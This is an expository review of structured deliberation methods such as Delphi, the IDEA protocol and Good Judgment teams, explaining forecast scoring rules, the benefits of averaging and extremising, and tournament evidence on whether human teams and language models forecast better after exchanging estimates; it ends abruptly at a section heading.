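# Structured deliberation and forecast accuracy in human teams and language models

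## Forecasts, scores and what counts as deliberation

Structured deliberation is a procedure for making forecasts in a group. Each member writes down an estimate in private, sees the other members' estimates or the reasons behind them, and then revises in private. The organiser combines the revised estimates into one group forecast, usually by taking their mean or median. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation designed in the 1950s for panels of experts. More recently, researchers have tried the same idea on large language models by showing each model the others' forecasts before it produces a final one.

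When several people forecast alone, the average of their forecasts is already more accurate than a typical member's. The question, for both people and models, is whether deliberation improves on that average enough to be worth the effort. Answering it requires a way to score forecasts and a careful choice of comparisons.

### Scoring a forecast

Most of the forecasts in this literature are probabilities for questions that later resolve yes or no. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) quotes a typical question about whether people will widely attribute a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The forecaster answers with a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast of 0.7 was good, since events with a 70 percent chance fail to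 happen three times in ten, so researchers score forecasters over many questions.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the measure for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those used today.

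Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, again averaged over questions. A forecast of 0.7 has a log loss of 0.357 if the event happens and 1.204 if it does not. Log loss has no upper limit, and it rises faster than the Brier score as a wrong forecast becomes more confident. If an event does not happen, moving the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles log loss from 2.30 to 4.61.

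Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70 percent chance. Their expected Brier score is 0.21 if they say 0.7 and worsens to 0.25 if they exaggerate and say 0.9. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property. Under that rule, the same person's expected penalty is 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so they would do better by exaggerating.

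Two proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Suppose 19 out of 20 events happen, and one forecaster says 0.999 every time while another says 0.8. The first forecaster has the better Brier score (0.050 against 0.070) but the worse log loss (0.346 against 0.292), because of the one miss. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. Some experiments on deliberation use one and some the other, so a small gain on one measure may not appear on the other.

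Calibration, a separate property, is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of the events. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a probability of 0.7, about seven should happen. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found the forecasters overconfident about rain. When they put the chance at 80 percent or more, it rained about half the time. For forecasts of quantities, an expert's 80 percent intervals should contain the true value in about eight cases out of ten.

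Good calibration alone is not very useful. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones, and would have scored 0.21 on today's scale. The actual forecasts, which did distinguish them, scored 0.095.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose three people forecast an event independently, at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.0867. The mean forecast is 0.733, and its squared error is 0.0711. This is 0.0156 lower than the members' average squared error, and the difference equals the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

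This holds for any set of numbers. Write *p<sub>i</sub>* for each of *n* forecasts, *p̄* for their mean and *o* for the outcome. Each person's miss splits into two parts, the distance from that person to the mean and the distance from the mean to the outcome. Squaring and averaging leaves a cross term, but it vanishes because distances from a mean always sum to zero. What remains is

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

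The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* and concluded that combining predictors is useful only if they disagree on some inputs.

The gain is the same whether or not the event happens. Had the event in the example not happened, all three forecasters would have done badly, with an average error of 0.5533, and the mean would have scored 0.5378, again 0.0156 better. The mean does not have to beat every forecaster to produce this gain. When the event happened, the person who said 0.9 did far better than the group, but the best forecaster on the next question may be someone else, and nobody knows in advance who.

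Many studies use the median, the middle forecast, as the aggregate (the single number that represents the group). *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains that the mean's error is never larger than the average individual error, and that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the group. When people estimate a date or a population, the truth often falls among their answers, and the median is then usually more accurate than over half of them. A yes-or-no outcome is at one end of the probability scale, so forecasts cannot fall on both sides of it and the median loses this extra advantage.

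The median has a practical advantage, though, because a few extreme answers barely move it. Alur and colleagues compared the median with the mean on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions. For forecasts from the general public, with about 49 people per question, the median scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586. The choice hardly mattered for superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments (0.1110 for the median, 0.1123 for the mean). It mattered even less for the researchers' own language-model system, where the median of ten runs scored 0.1138 and the mean 0.1140. A single run scored 0.1182 on average. On a second set of questions, most of the benefit of combining runs came from the first five.

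These are the numbers that deliberation has to beat. The gain from averaging is modest, but it comes without anyone reading anyone else's reasons.

### What counts as structured deliberation

*Group-based forecasting* (Kerr and Tindale, 2011) divides the ways of getting a forecast from a group into four types: statistical aggregation, prediction markets, the Delphi method and face-to-face discussion. Structured deliberation covers Delphi and related methods. Its distinguishing feature is the sequence of private estimate, exchange, private revision and combination by a fixed rule. Forecasts made before the exchange are first-round estimates, and those made after it are second-round estimates. Forecasters may exchange only numbers, or they may also share their rationales, the written reasons for their probabilities.

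Open discussion has no such sequence. People talk until a view emerges, often without having committed to a number beforehand. Dalkey worried that members feel pressure to conform, and that whoever talks most has the most influence, which has little to do with what they know. Structured procedures can still include discussion. The IDEA protocol, a more recent relative of Delphi, has a facilitated discussion in the middle, but members give their final estimates privately and don't have to agree (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*).

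Voting can pick the likelier answer, but it gives no usable probability because it discards most of the information in each forecast. Three forecasters at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 would all vote "yes", and so would three forecasters at 0.51.

Prediction markets come closer to structured deliberation. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs, so a contract that pays one dollar and trades at 62 cents implies a probability of about 62 percent. Traders learn from each other through the price, which everyone can see and which can move fast. Alur and colleagues describe a market on whether the AI model Grok 4 would come out before the end of 2025. When Elon Musk announced a release date just after July 4, the implied probability jumped to between 95 and 99 percent. But traders don't have to explain their reasoning, they have no set time to revise their forecasts, and their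 influence depends on how much money they put in.

Some experiments are borderline cases of deliberation. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three language models answer alone and then chat for up to ten rounds with instructions to reach a consensus. The group's answer therefore came from negotiation rather than from a formula that combines private revisions. In most of their experiments, they also asked each model for a new private answer after the chat, which meets the definition. The procedure is not a debate in the usual sense, since no model had to defend an assigned side in front of a judge.

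### Three comparisons

Claims that "deliberation works" rest on comparisons of quite different kinds, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most common comparison, between a group and an individual, is also the least informative. By the identity above, the mean forecast of any group does at least as well as its average member, even if the members never speak. A better score for the group therefore supports using groups but cannot show that deliberation is worthwhile.

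In one of Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' experiments, about half of the improvement from a single model's guess to a group's consensus came from averaging. The task was estimation rather than forecasting. The models looked at photographs of a jar and guessed how many plastic disks it held. A single model working alone had an average error of 0.230 (in squared logarithmic units, so that doubling and halving the true number count as equally bad). Averaging three models' opening guesses reduced the error to 0.195, and the consensus they reached after talking had an error of 0.164.

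The comparison also depends on which individual the group is measured against. In a second experiment the same three models forecast the 2026 football World Cup, and one of them, Google's Gemini, was more accurate alone than the combined deliberating groups. The best member is a much harder standard to beat than the average member. It is also a somewhat unfair one, because Gemini had not been the best of the three on every task and no one could have known beforehand that it would be the best on this one.

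Researchers can study the effect of deliberation itself by comparing a group's first-round and second-round aggregates. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, note that combining a Delphi panel's answers after any round amounts to forming a "statistical group", their term for people who never interact and whose answers are averaged. After round one the panel has not yet interacted, so its aggregate is the simple average that deliberation is supposed to improve on, from the same people answering the same questions. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used this design for language models, scoring the median of three forecasts before and after the models read each other's reasoning.

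Researchers have to compare the aggregate forecasts. Suppose the forecasters at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 see each other's numbers and all move to the mean, 0.733. Their average individual error falls from 0.0867 to 0.0711, so an experimenter could truthfully report that people became more accurate after the exchange. But the group forecast is still 0.733, and the individuals have gained only what averaging would have provided anyway. For the group to gain, the exchange must shift the mean toward the outcome. If the person at 0.9 knows something and persuades the others to move to 0.85, the group's error drops to 0.018. If everyone instead defers to the person at 0.6, it rises to 0.16.

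Comparisons between rounds can mislead in two other ways. First, if weaker forecasters drop out after round one, the second round will look better for that reason alone. Hemming and colleagues lost 18 of their 76 participants after round one and excluded them from both rounds' group averages when comparing the two. Second, people may improve just by considering a question again. A control group whose members estimate twice and see nothing in between can test for this, and Rowe and Wright cite studies in which such groups did as well as groups that received feedback, or better. Without that control, a gain between rounds shows only that the procedure as a whole helped, not that the exchange did.

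The remaining comparison is between a deliberating group and an equally large set of independent forecasts. It bears most directly on the choice facing someone with twelve forecasters, who can either average their forecasts or have them deliberate first. In the World Cup experiment, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had twelve independent forecasts for each of 44 events and the consensus answers of four groups of three. The average of the four consensus answers was closer to the outcome than the average of the independent forecasts in 31 of the 44 events. The independent forecasts were the groups' own opening forecasts, so this comparison is also one between rounds. A separate set of forecasters who never deliberate would make a cleaner test.

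Groups with the same number of models can also differ in effort. Three models that each forecast twice produce six forecasts, and six independent forecasts might have done just as well. This is a serious objection for small groups, because Alur and colleagues found that much of the benefit of averaging came from the first five forecasts.

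## How Delphi, IDEA and forecasting teams work, step by step

Delphi, the IDEA protocol and the online teams of the Good Judgment Project all collect individual forecasts and combine them with a formula into one number. They differ in how forecasters exchange information between those two steps. A Delphi panellist may see only a median and a few anonymous arguments, while a member of a Good Judgment team could argue with a dozen colleagues on a website for months.

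### Delphi at RAND

In the first Delphi experiment, in the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount, and which industries it should target. The panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The study was secret, and Dalkey and Helmer did not describe it publicly until about ten years later, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963).

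*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes how the experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, instead of debating face to face. They were interviewed after the first and third questionnaires. In the first interview, each expert had to reconstruct the reasoning behind their estimate and break the number of bombs down by industry. The opening estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs. By the last round, the highest estimate was about three times the lowest. This narrowing showed that the experts had moved closer to agreement, but nobody could check whether their estimates had become more accurate.

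RAND later settled on a routine of four questionnaires. Brown illustrates it with a forecast of the world's population in 2000:

1. Each panellist gives an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 (highest) to 4.
2. The organisers report the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. Panellists may revise, and they give their reasons.
3. The organisers report the new median and range and summarise the arguments for high estimates (such as medical advances) and low ones (such as wider use of birth control). Panellists say which arguments fail to convince them, and why.
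4. The organisers circulate these criticisms, and everyone gives a final estimate. The median is the panel's answer.

The organisers invite panellists whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967, *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*). Asking only these panellists saves effort, and an unusual estimate may come from unusual knowledge or from a mistake, either of which is worth finding. But people in the middle can hold similar estimates for different reasons, and Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from everyone.

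Anonymity protects panellists from the social pressures of open discussion. The organisers' control over feedback reduces what Dalkey called "noise", the talk in meetings that serves personal or group interests instead of helping to solve the problem. However, this makes the panel dependent on the organisers' summaries. If the organisers leave out an important argument, panellists can't reintroduce it until the next round.

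Rowe and Wright advise stopping when the answers are stable, usually after three rounds. Stable answers may still be far apart, and if panellists have good reasons to differ, further rounds to force agreement would be a mistake. They also warn that laboratory studies often used a simplified Delphi, in which the panellists were students rather than experts and the feedback gave average answers without reasons. Results for "Delphi" therefore come from several rather different procedures.

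### IDEA and the four-step question

Hemming and colleagues used IDEA to forecast 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, including water temperature, turtle strandings and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish. They recruited people at a marine science conference, through their own contacts and by recommendation. Each participant could nominate three experts and three non-experts who might have some insight. They sought both groups because credentials and reputation are poor predictors of how well someone will judge uncertain facts.

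Participants chose code names, and the researchers randomly divided the 76 who completed the first round into eight groups of nine or ten. The researchers supplied past data only if it was public and needed to clarify a question, because a number printed beside a question can pull estimates towards it. Participants then had two weeks to investigate and answer alone.

For each quantity, they gave four numbers: a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and their confidence, as a percentage, that the truth would fall between the bounds. Rowe and Wright note that people who begin with a central value tend to stay too close to it when they set a range, and asking for the bounds first helps to avoid this. Earlier research had found that letting people state their own confidence made their intervals less overconfident.

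The organisers can't directly compare one person's 60 percent interval with another's 90 percent interval, so they stretch or shrink all of them to a common level, here 80 percent. With *L*, *U* and *B* for the lower bound, upper bound and best estimate, and *c* for the stated confidence, the new bounds are

$$L_{80} = B - (B - L)\,\frac{80}{c}, \qquad U_{80} = B + (U - B)\,\frac{80}{c}$$

Suppose someone's best estimate is 0.20 starfish per survey tow, with bounds of 0.08 and 0.50 and a confidence of 60 percent. The distance from the best estimate to each bound grows by a third, so the interval becomes 0.04 to 0.60. This crude adjustment can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of starfish, which the researchers cut off at zero. Participants see the adjusted interval and can change it in the second round.

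Yes-or-no questions fit the format less well, because a probability already expresses uncertainty and it is hard to say what an interval around the probability of a one-off event means. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, still recommend asking for bounds, because this may make people think about how they could be wrong. They would use only the best estimate in later calculations, and they describe the benefit of asking for bounds as a sensible intuition that researchers have not tested enough.

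After the first round, each reef group received a chart of its members' anonymous estimates, their average and any comments. For ten days, participants emailed comments to a facilitator, who sent the group a compiled version each day and asked people with high and low estimates to explain themselves. Some of the problems were very basic. On the starfish question, one participant corrected an estimate of 60 per tow to 0.6. Another realized they had placed the reef near the wrong town and cut their estimate to 4. The survey later found 0.14 per tow. Two of the 14 questions also turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collected the data had reviewed them, so the facilitator clarified both.

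Participants then filled in a new form in private. Of the 58 who took part in this round, 45 changed at least one estimate. The researchers averaged the lower bounds, best estimates and upper bounds separately to get each group's answer.

### One question, five forecasters

Suppose a city is building a tram line from its airport to its harbour, and five forecasters must give the probability that it will open by 30 June. The question resolves as yes only if passengers can ride the whole line by that date. Each forecaster investigates alone and gives a lowest, highest and best estimate. The best estimates before and after discussion are as follows.

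| Forecaster | First estimate | Second estimate | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.35 | 0.30 | Learned about certification delays |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.40 | No change |
| Chloe | 0.85 | 0.25 | Had misread the resolution rule |
| Dev | 0.30 | 0.30 | No change |
| Elif | 0.60 | 0.40 | Learned about certification delays |
| **Mean** | **0.50** | **0.33** | |

The facilitator circulates the first estimates under code names and asks for reasons from both ends of the range. Chloe writes that the airport section already has an opening date in May. Dev points out that one section is not enough, and the facilitator adds a sentence to the question saying so. Ben then reports that the city's last two tram lines each waited four months for a safety certificate after test runs began, and that test runs to the harbour started only in March. Ana and Elif had not known this.

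The group's forecast falls by 0.17, with 0.12 due to Chloe's correction and 0.05 to Ben's information. If the line opens late, the Brier score of the mean improves from 0.25 to 0.11, but most of the change came from clearing up a misunderstanding, which better wording at the start would have prevented without deliberation. If the line opens on time, the score worsens to 0.45, so a discussion can correct a real mistake and still move the group further from the outcome on that question.

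### Private estimates or an agreed judgement

The five forecasters' final estimates range from 0.25 to 0.40, and nobody asks them to agree on a single number. Chloe can therefore drop her first estimate without losing face, and Dev can keep his without having to win an argument. If they had to agree, the result would depend partly on who was most persuasive or most reluctant to give way. Private second estimates also leave a record of who changed their mind. In the IDEA data that Hanea and colleagues discuss, experts tended to stay close to their first judgements and moved only when they heard good reasons.

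Many organisations nevertheless want consensus. Hemming and colleagues note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Union for Conservation of Nature call for consensus in group judgements in their policies, but give little or no advice on how to reach it.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first write down their own views in private. A facilitator then leads a discussion in which they try to agree on one probability distribution for the group. In later versions, the organisers average the experts' views if they can't agree. Evidence on SHELF's accuracy is limited. Hanea and colleagues knew of only one study that had tested it, with just three experts. The agreed judgement was more accurate than each expert's first estimate, but the study did not show that discussion was the reason, since simple averaging can also beat every member when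 their errors offset one another.

SHELF and IDEA both rely on a facilitator who can manage a group, keep the discussion on the evidence and draw out quieter members. The effect of the facilitator's skill on the result is unknown, and Hanea and colleagues found no study of it in this setting.

### Good Judgment teams

The Good Judgment Project was one of five university-based groups in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which had 199 questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

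The project recruited forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests, but they did not have to be experts on the countries concerned. Their average age was 36, and 83 percent were men. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone while seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts, to join a team or to trade in a prediction market.

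Teams had up to 25 members in the first year and up to 15 in the second. The researchers also put the 60 best performers from the first year, called superforecasters, in five teams of 12. Members found their own information and used a team website to post news articles, explain their forecasts and criticise one another's reasoning. They could mention their forecasts in these posts, but the site did not systematically display them. Teammates' reasons were therefore more prominent than their numbers, unlike in a Delphi panel that receives only medians.

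Mellers and colleagues trained team members to insist on high standards of evidence, explain their forecasts and criticise constructively. They do not mention a moderator or list anonymity among the teams' features. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) suggest in *The Good Judgment Project* that writing at different times may also have weakened the influence of senior or talkative members, though they had no face-to-face teams for comparison.

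The forecasting teams did not work in rounds. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and members could revise their forecasts whenever they liked. Each person submitted their own probability, so the team never had to agree. Payment did not depend on accuracy, but leaderboards showed individual and team scores. The team score was the median of the members' scores. The researchers chose the median over the mean "to encourage harmony", presumably because one bad forecaster could not much worsen the team's score.

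This procedure is looser than Delphi or IDEA. A member could read the whole discussion before making a first forecast, so the researchers had no set of independent first estimates to compare with the final ones. To measure the effect of working in a team, they had to compare team members with people randomly assigned to work alone.

The main design choices of the four procedures are these:

| Procedure | What forecasters see | Anonymity | Rounds | How the group forecast is made |
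|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Median and range, often with summarised reasons | Yes | Usually two to four | Formula, usually the median |
| IDEA | Individual estimates, their average, and reasons | Code names in the reef study | Two | Formula, usually the mean |
| Sheffield framework | First judgements, then open discussion | Only the first judgements are private | One private round, then a group judgement | Agreement, or an average if that fails |
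| Good Judgment teams | Mostly reasons and shared articles | Not a stated feature | None; updates at any time | Formula applied to individual forecasts |

### Combining the final forecasts

The simplest choice is to give everyone equal weight. For yes-or-no questions, this means taking the mean or median of the final probabilities.

Combining intervals takes more care. Suppose one expert's 80 percent interval is 0 to 10 and another's is 90 to 100. Averaging the bounds gives 45 to 55, a narrow range in which neither expert expected to find the truth. IDEA groups often average bounds like this, and Hemming concludes in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* that the method produces informative but overconfident intervals. Averaging the experts' full probability distributions instead would keep substantial probability on both ranges.

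**Weights from past performance.** If some forecasters are reliably better than others, it makes sense to give their forecasts more weight. The best-known scheme is the Classical Model, developed by Roger Cooke. Experts answer calibration questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Over many questions, the true value should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th percentiles 45% of the time, and so on. Experts get more weight if their results fit this pattern and their intervals are narrow.

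The test is stricter than counting how many intervals contain the true value. In an example from Hemming, an expert answers ten questions. The true value falls below the expert's 5th percentile once and between the 5th and 50th percentiles nine times. Nine of the ten intervals contain the true value, as they should, but the expert's median is too high every time. The Classical Model gives this expert a calibration score of 0.003, where 1 is perfect.

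Hanea and colleagues report that, in a collection of 63 professional studies with 322 experts, weighting experts by their performance usually produced better-calibrated and more informative group answers than weighting them equally. But performance weights require calibration questions that resemble the real ones, and these are hard to find. Rowe and Wright add that past success may have been luck, and that forecasters rarely have long, comparable records outside repetitive tasks such as weather forecasting. Self-assessment is no substitute, because in the reef study Hemming found only negligible correlations between how highly people rated their knowledge and how accurate they were.

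Weights also matter less once discussion has brought the forecasts closer together. In the tram example, any set of weights would produce a final forecast between 0.25 and 0.40, compared with 0.30 to 0.85 before the discussion.

**Weights for recent forecasts.** Good Judgment also had to deal with forecasters updating at different times. Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues explain in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* that teams in the tournament had to submit a forecast for every question every day. Few people might have updated on a given day, so Ungar and colleagues kept older forecasts but reduced their weight exponentially, with a time constant of a couple of days. If the time constant is two days, a two-day-old forecast counts 37 percent as much as a new one, and a six-day-old forecast counts 5 percent as much.

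**Extremising** pushes the average forecast towards 0 or 1, and it was the adjustment that helped Good Judgment most. Averages tend to be too close to 0.5 when some members lack information that others have. Suppose half of a group has good evidence that an event has a probability of 0.9, while the other half knows nothing and says 0.5. The mean is 0.7, even though nobody has evidence for going below 0.9.

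A common way to extremise multiplies the log-odds of the average by a constant. If *p* is the average and *q* the adjusted forecast, then

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An *a* of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a larger *a* pushes it further from 0.5. In the example, an *a* of about 2.6 would move the forecast from 0.7 back to 0.9, and an *a* of 3 would move it to 0.93. Ungar and colleagues used an *a* of 3 to 4. They got better results by averaging before extremising than by extremising first, partly because an individual forecast of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. Taking the median worked almost as well.

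Extremising an average that is already correct worsens its expected Brier score. Ungar and colleagues saw no reason to expect one value of *a* to suit every problem, and suggested that making no adjustment may be best if everyone gives the same forecast.

Deliberation makes the choice harder. The argument for extremising is that people hold different evidence, and a good discussion shares it. With *a* = 3, the tram group's 0.33 would become 0.11, which is difficult to defend when all five forecasters have seen the same evidence and none went below 0.25. But Ungar and colleagues got their lowest errors by weighting team forecasts, discounting them for age and extremising them, so their teams' averages were apparently still too cautious after months of discussion.

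## Teams against individuals in forecasting tournaments

The evidence that teamwork improved Good Judgment's forecasts comes from experiments that Mellers and colleagues ran in the tournament's first two years. The experiments compared people randomly assigned to teams with people assigned to work alone.

### The randomised comparison

The first year began with 1,593 people submitting probabilities, in nine groups averaging 177 people. In three groups, people worked alone. In another three, they worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts (the "crowd-belief" condition). In the last three, they worked in teams. Another 653 people traded in a prediction market.

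Each condition came in three versions: no training, scenario training and probability training. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and to use decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average existing estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Each course took about 45 minutes. Because every condition had the same three versions, the researchers could compare team members with lone forecasters who had taken the same course.

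For the second year, the researchers kept what had worked best and removed scenario training and the crowd-belief condition. They put slightly more than 200 people in each of four groups: alone or in a team, with or without probability training. Only 7 percent of participants dropped out in the first year and 3 percent in the second, so dropouts probably explain little of the results.

The table gives average Brier scores for individual forecasters on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores are on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, so someone who always says 50 percent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

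| Condition | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, crowd-belief | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, crowd-belief | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Year 1, team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 1, team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
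| Year 2, alone | None | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, alone | Probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, team | None | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, team | Probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecaster team | Probability | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Team members forecast more accurately than people working alone in both years, and the gap was widest shortly before questions closed. In the last week of first-year questions, untrained team members averaged a score of 0.22, while untrained people working alone averaged 0.31 (lower scores are better). The difference was much too large to be due to chance, and it remained when the researchers used logarithmic scores.

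In the first year, probability training helped less as a question went on, while being in a team helped more. In a question's first week, training improved a lone forecaster's score by 0.04, and placing an untrained person in a team improved that person's score by 0.02. By the last week, training improved scores by 0.02 and teams by 0.09. In the second year, untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else, which suggests that people who already had one form of help gained less from the other.

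Participants chose which questions to answer, and team members answered fewer of them, so teams might have scored better by avoiding hard questions. Mellers and colleagues guarded against this in their main tests by standardising scores within each question, so that people were compared only with others who answered the same question.

Teams could still be badly wrong. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Lowering the forecast as time ran out was reasonable, but it led to worse scores on this question.

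### What discussion adds to seeing the numbers

Team members were the most accurate, followed by crowd-belief forecasters, who saw the crowd's numbers, and then people who worked alone without seeing them. Averaged over the three kinds of training, the first-year scores (lower is better) in the first week were 0.42 for people working alone, 0.39 for crowd-belief forecasters and 0.38 for team members. In the last week they were 0.30, 0.27 and 0.22.

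At the start of a question, people who only saw other forecasts got most of the benefit that team members got. By the end, they got about a third of it. This makes sense if discussion helps mainly by spreading news, since there is little news to spread in the first week. But these estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages, and there are two problems with using them to measure the value of discussion.

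Forecasters who see the crowd's numbers can improve their own scores just by moving towards the middle, without changing the group's average forecast. This could explain all of the crowd-belief result. It could also explain some of the team result, because team members were free to mention their forecasts to each other.

The team condition also differed from the crowd-belief condition in more than discussion. Teams did not systematically see their members' forecasts, but they did have training in teamwork and a team leaderboard. Laboratory experiments on social influence can more cleanly separate the effect of seeing other people's estimates from the effect of learning their reasons.

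### Teamwork as a package

Teammates in the tournament swapped links, criticised each other's arguments and competed against other teams, and they could also divide up the reading. Random assignment shows that this combination improved individual accuracy, but not how much of the improvement came from deliberation. It would have helped to include one group that shared articles but never discussed forecasts, and another whose members worked alone while their scores counted towards a team ranking.

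There is some indirect evidence about which parts of teamwork may have helped. Team members who posted more comments tended to have better accuracy scores, with correlations of −0.19 in the first year and −0.22 in the second (lower scores are better). This is weak evidence that commenting helped, since keen and well-informed people probably comment more. Team members also forecast slightly more often, making 1.5 forecasts per question in the first year compared with 1.3 for the others. The team effect remained when Mellers and colleagues controlled for how often people updated and when they first answered.

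Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Being in a team correlated at −0.30 with a person's relative Brier score, where lower scores are better, and probability training correlated at −0.17. Squaring these correlations shows that teamwork accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in accuracy and training for about 3 percent. Both shares are modest but large enough to matter to anyone running a forecasting programme. How often people updated their forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy, at −0.49.

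They then fitted a statistical model in which teamwork could improve accuracy directly, or by making people update more often and spend longer on a question before answering. Multiplying the coefficients along each path attributes about 30 percent of the team effect to those two habits. Teams seem to have made people work harder, but most of the effect came from something else. However, people were not randomly assigned to update often or think for longer, so the effect attributed to those habits could be due to enthusiasm.

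### Combined forecasts from teams, individuals and markets

All of these scores measure individual forecasters. An organisation that wants a single forecast cares more about whether a team's combined forecast is more accurate than the combined forecast of people who never spoke to each other.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Atanasov and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether teams forecast better than individuals. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 Good Judgment participants to prediction markets or to "prediction polls", in which people submit probabilities and the organisers combine them. Some of the poll forecasters worked alone and others in teams. The forecasts covered 261 events over two seasons.

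The market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. Atanasov and colleagues then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the result for underconfidence or overconfidence (usually by extremising). With these adjustments, the team polls beat the market. Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, a university account of the study, describes the adjusted team polls as the most accurate method, which also puts them ahead of the polls of people working alone. The comparison excluded superforecasters, as Atanasov told Penn Today in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

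This result is the tournament's best evidence that teamwork improves the aggregate forecast as well as the forecasts of individual members. It also shows how much accuracy depended on the method of combining forecasts. A simple mean gives a six-week-old forecast as much weight as one made this morning, while a market price is always current, so the mean's worse performance is little evidence about the quality of the forecasters. Weighting was still needed with team discussion, and both contributed to the best result.

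Teams gained most over lone forecasters near the end of a question, but their advantage over the market was largest at the start of long questions, and they roughly tied with it in the last few weeks. This may be because traders respond to late news as fast as any team but have little reason to tie up money early in a question that will not pay out for months.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller advantage for teams. It used 136 questions from the tournament's fourth season and a different kind of market, in which an automated trader always quotes a price. This design works better when few people are trading. The ordinary teams' combined forecast scored 0.203 and the ordinary market 0.215, again on the 0-to-2 scale. Among superforecasters, the teams scored 0.156 and the market 0.173. Teams did better both times, but the overall difference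 of 0.015 was not statistically significant. The older market's weaknesses may explain some of the teams' advantage in the earlier study.

### Putting the best forecasters together

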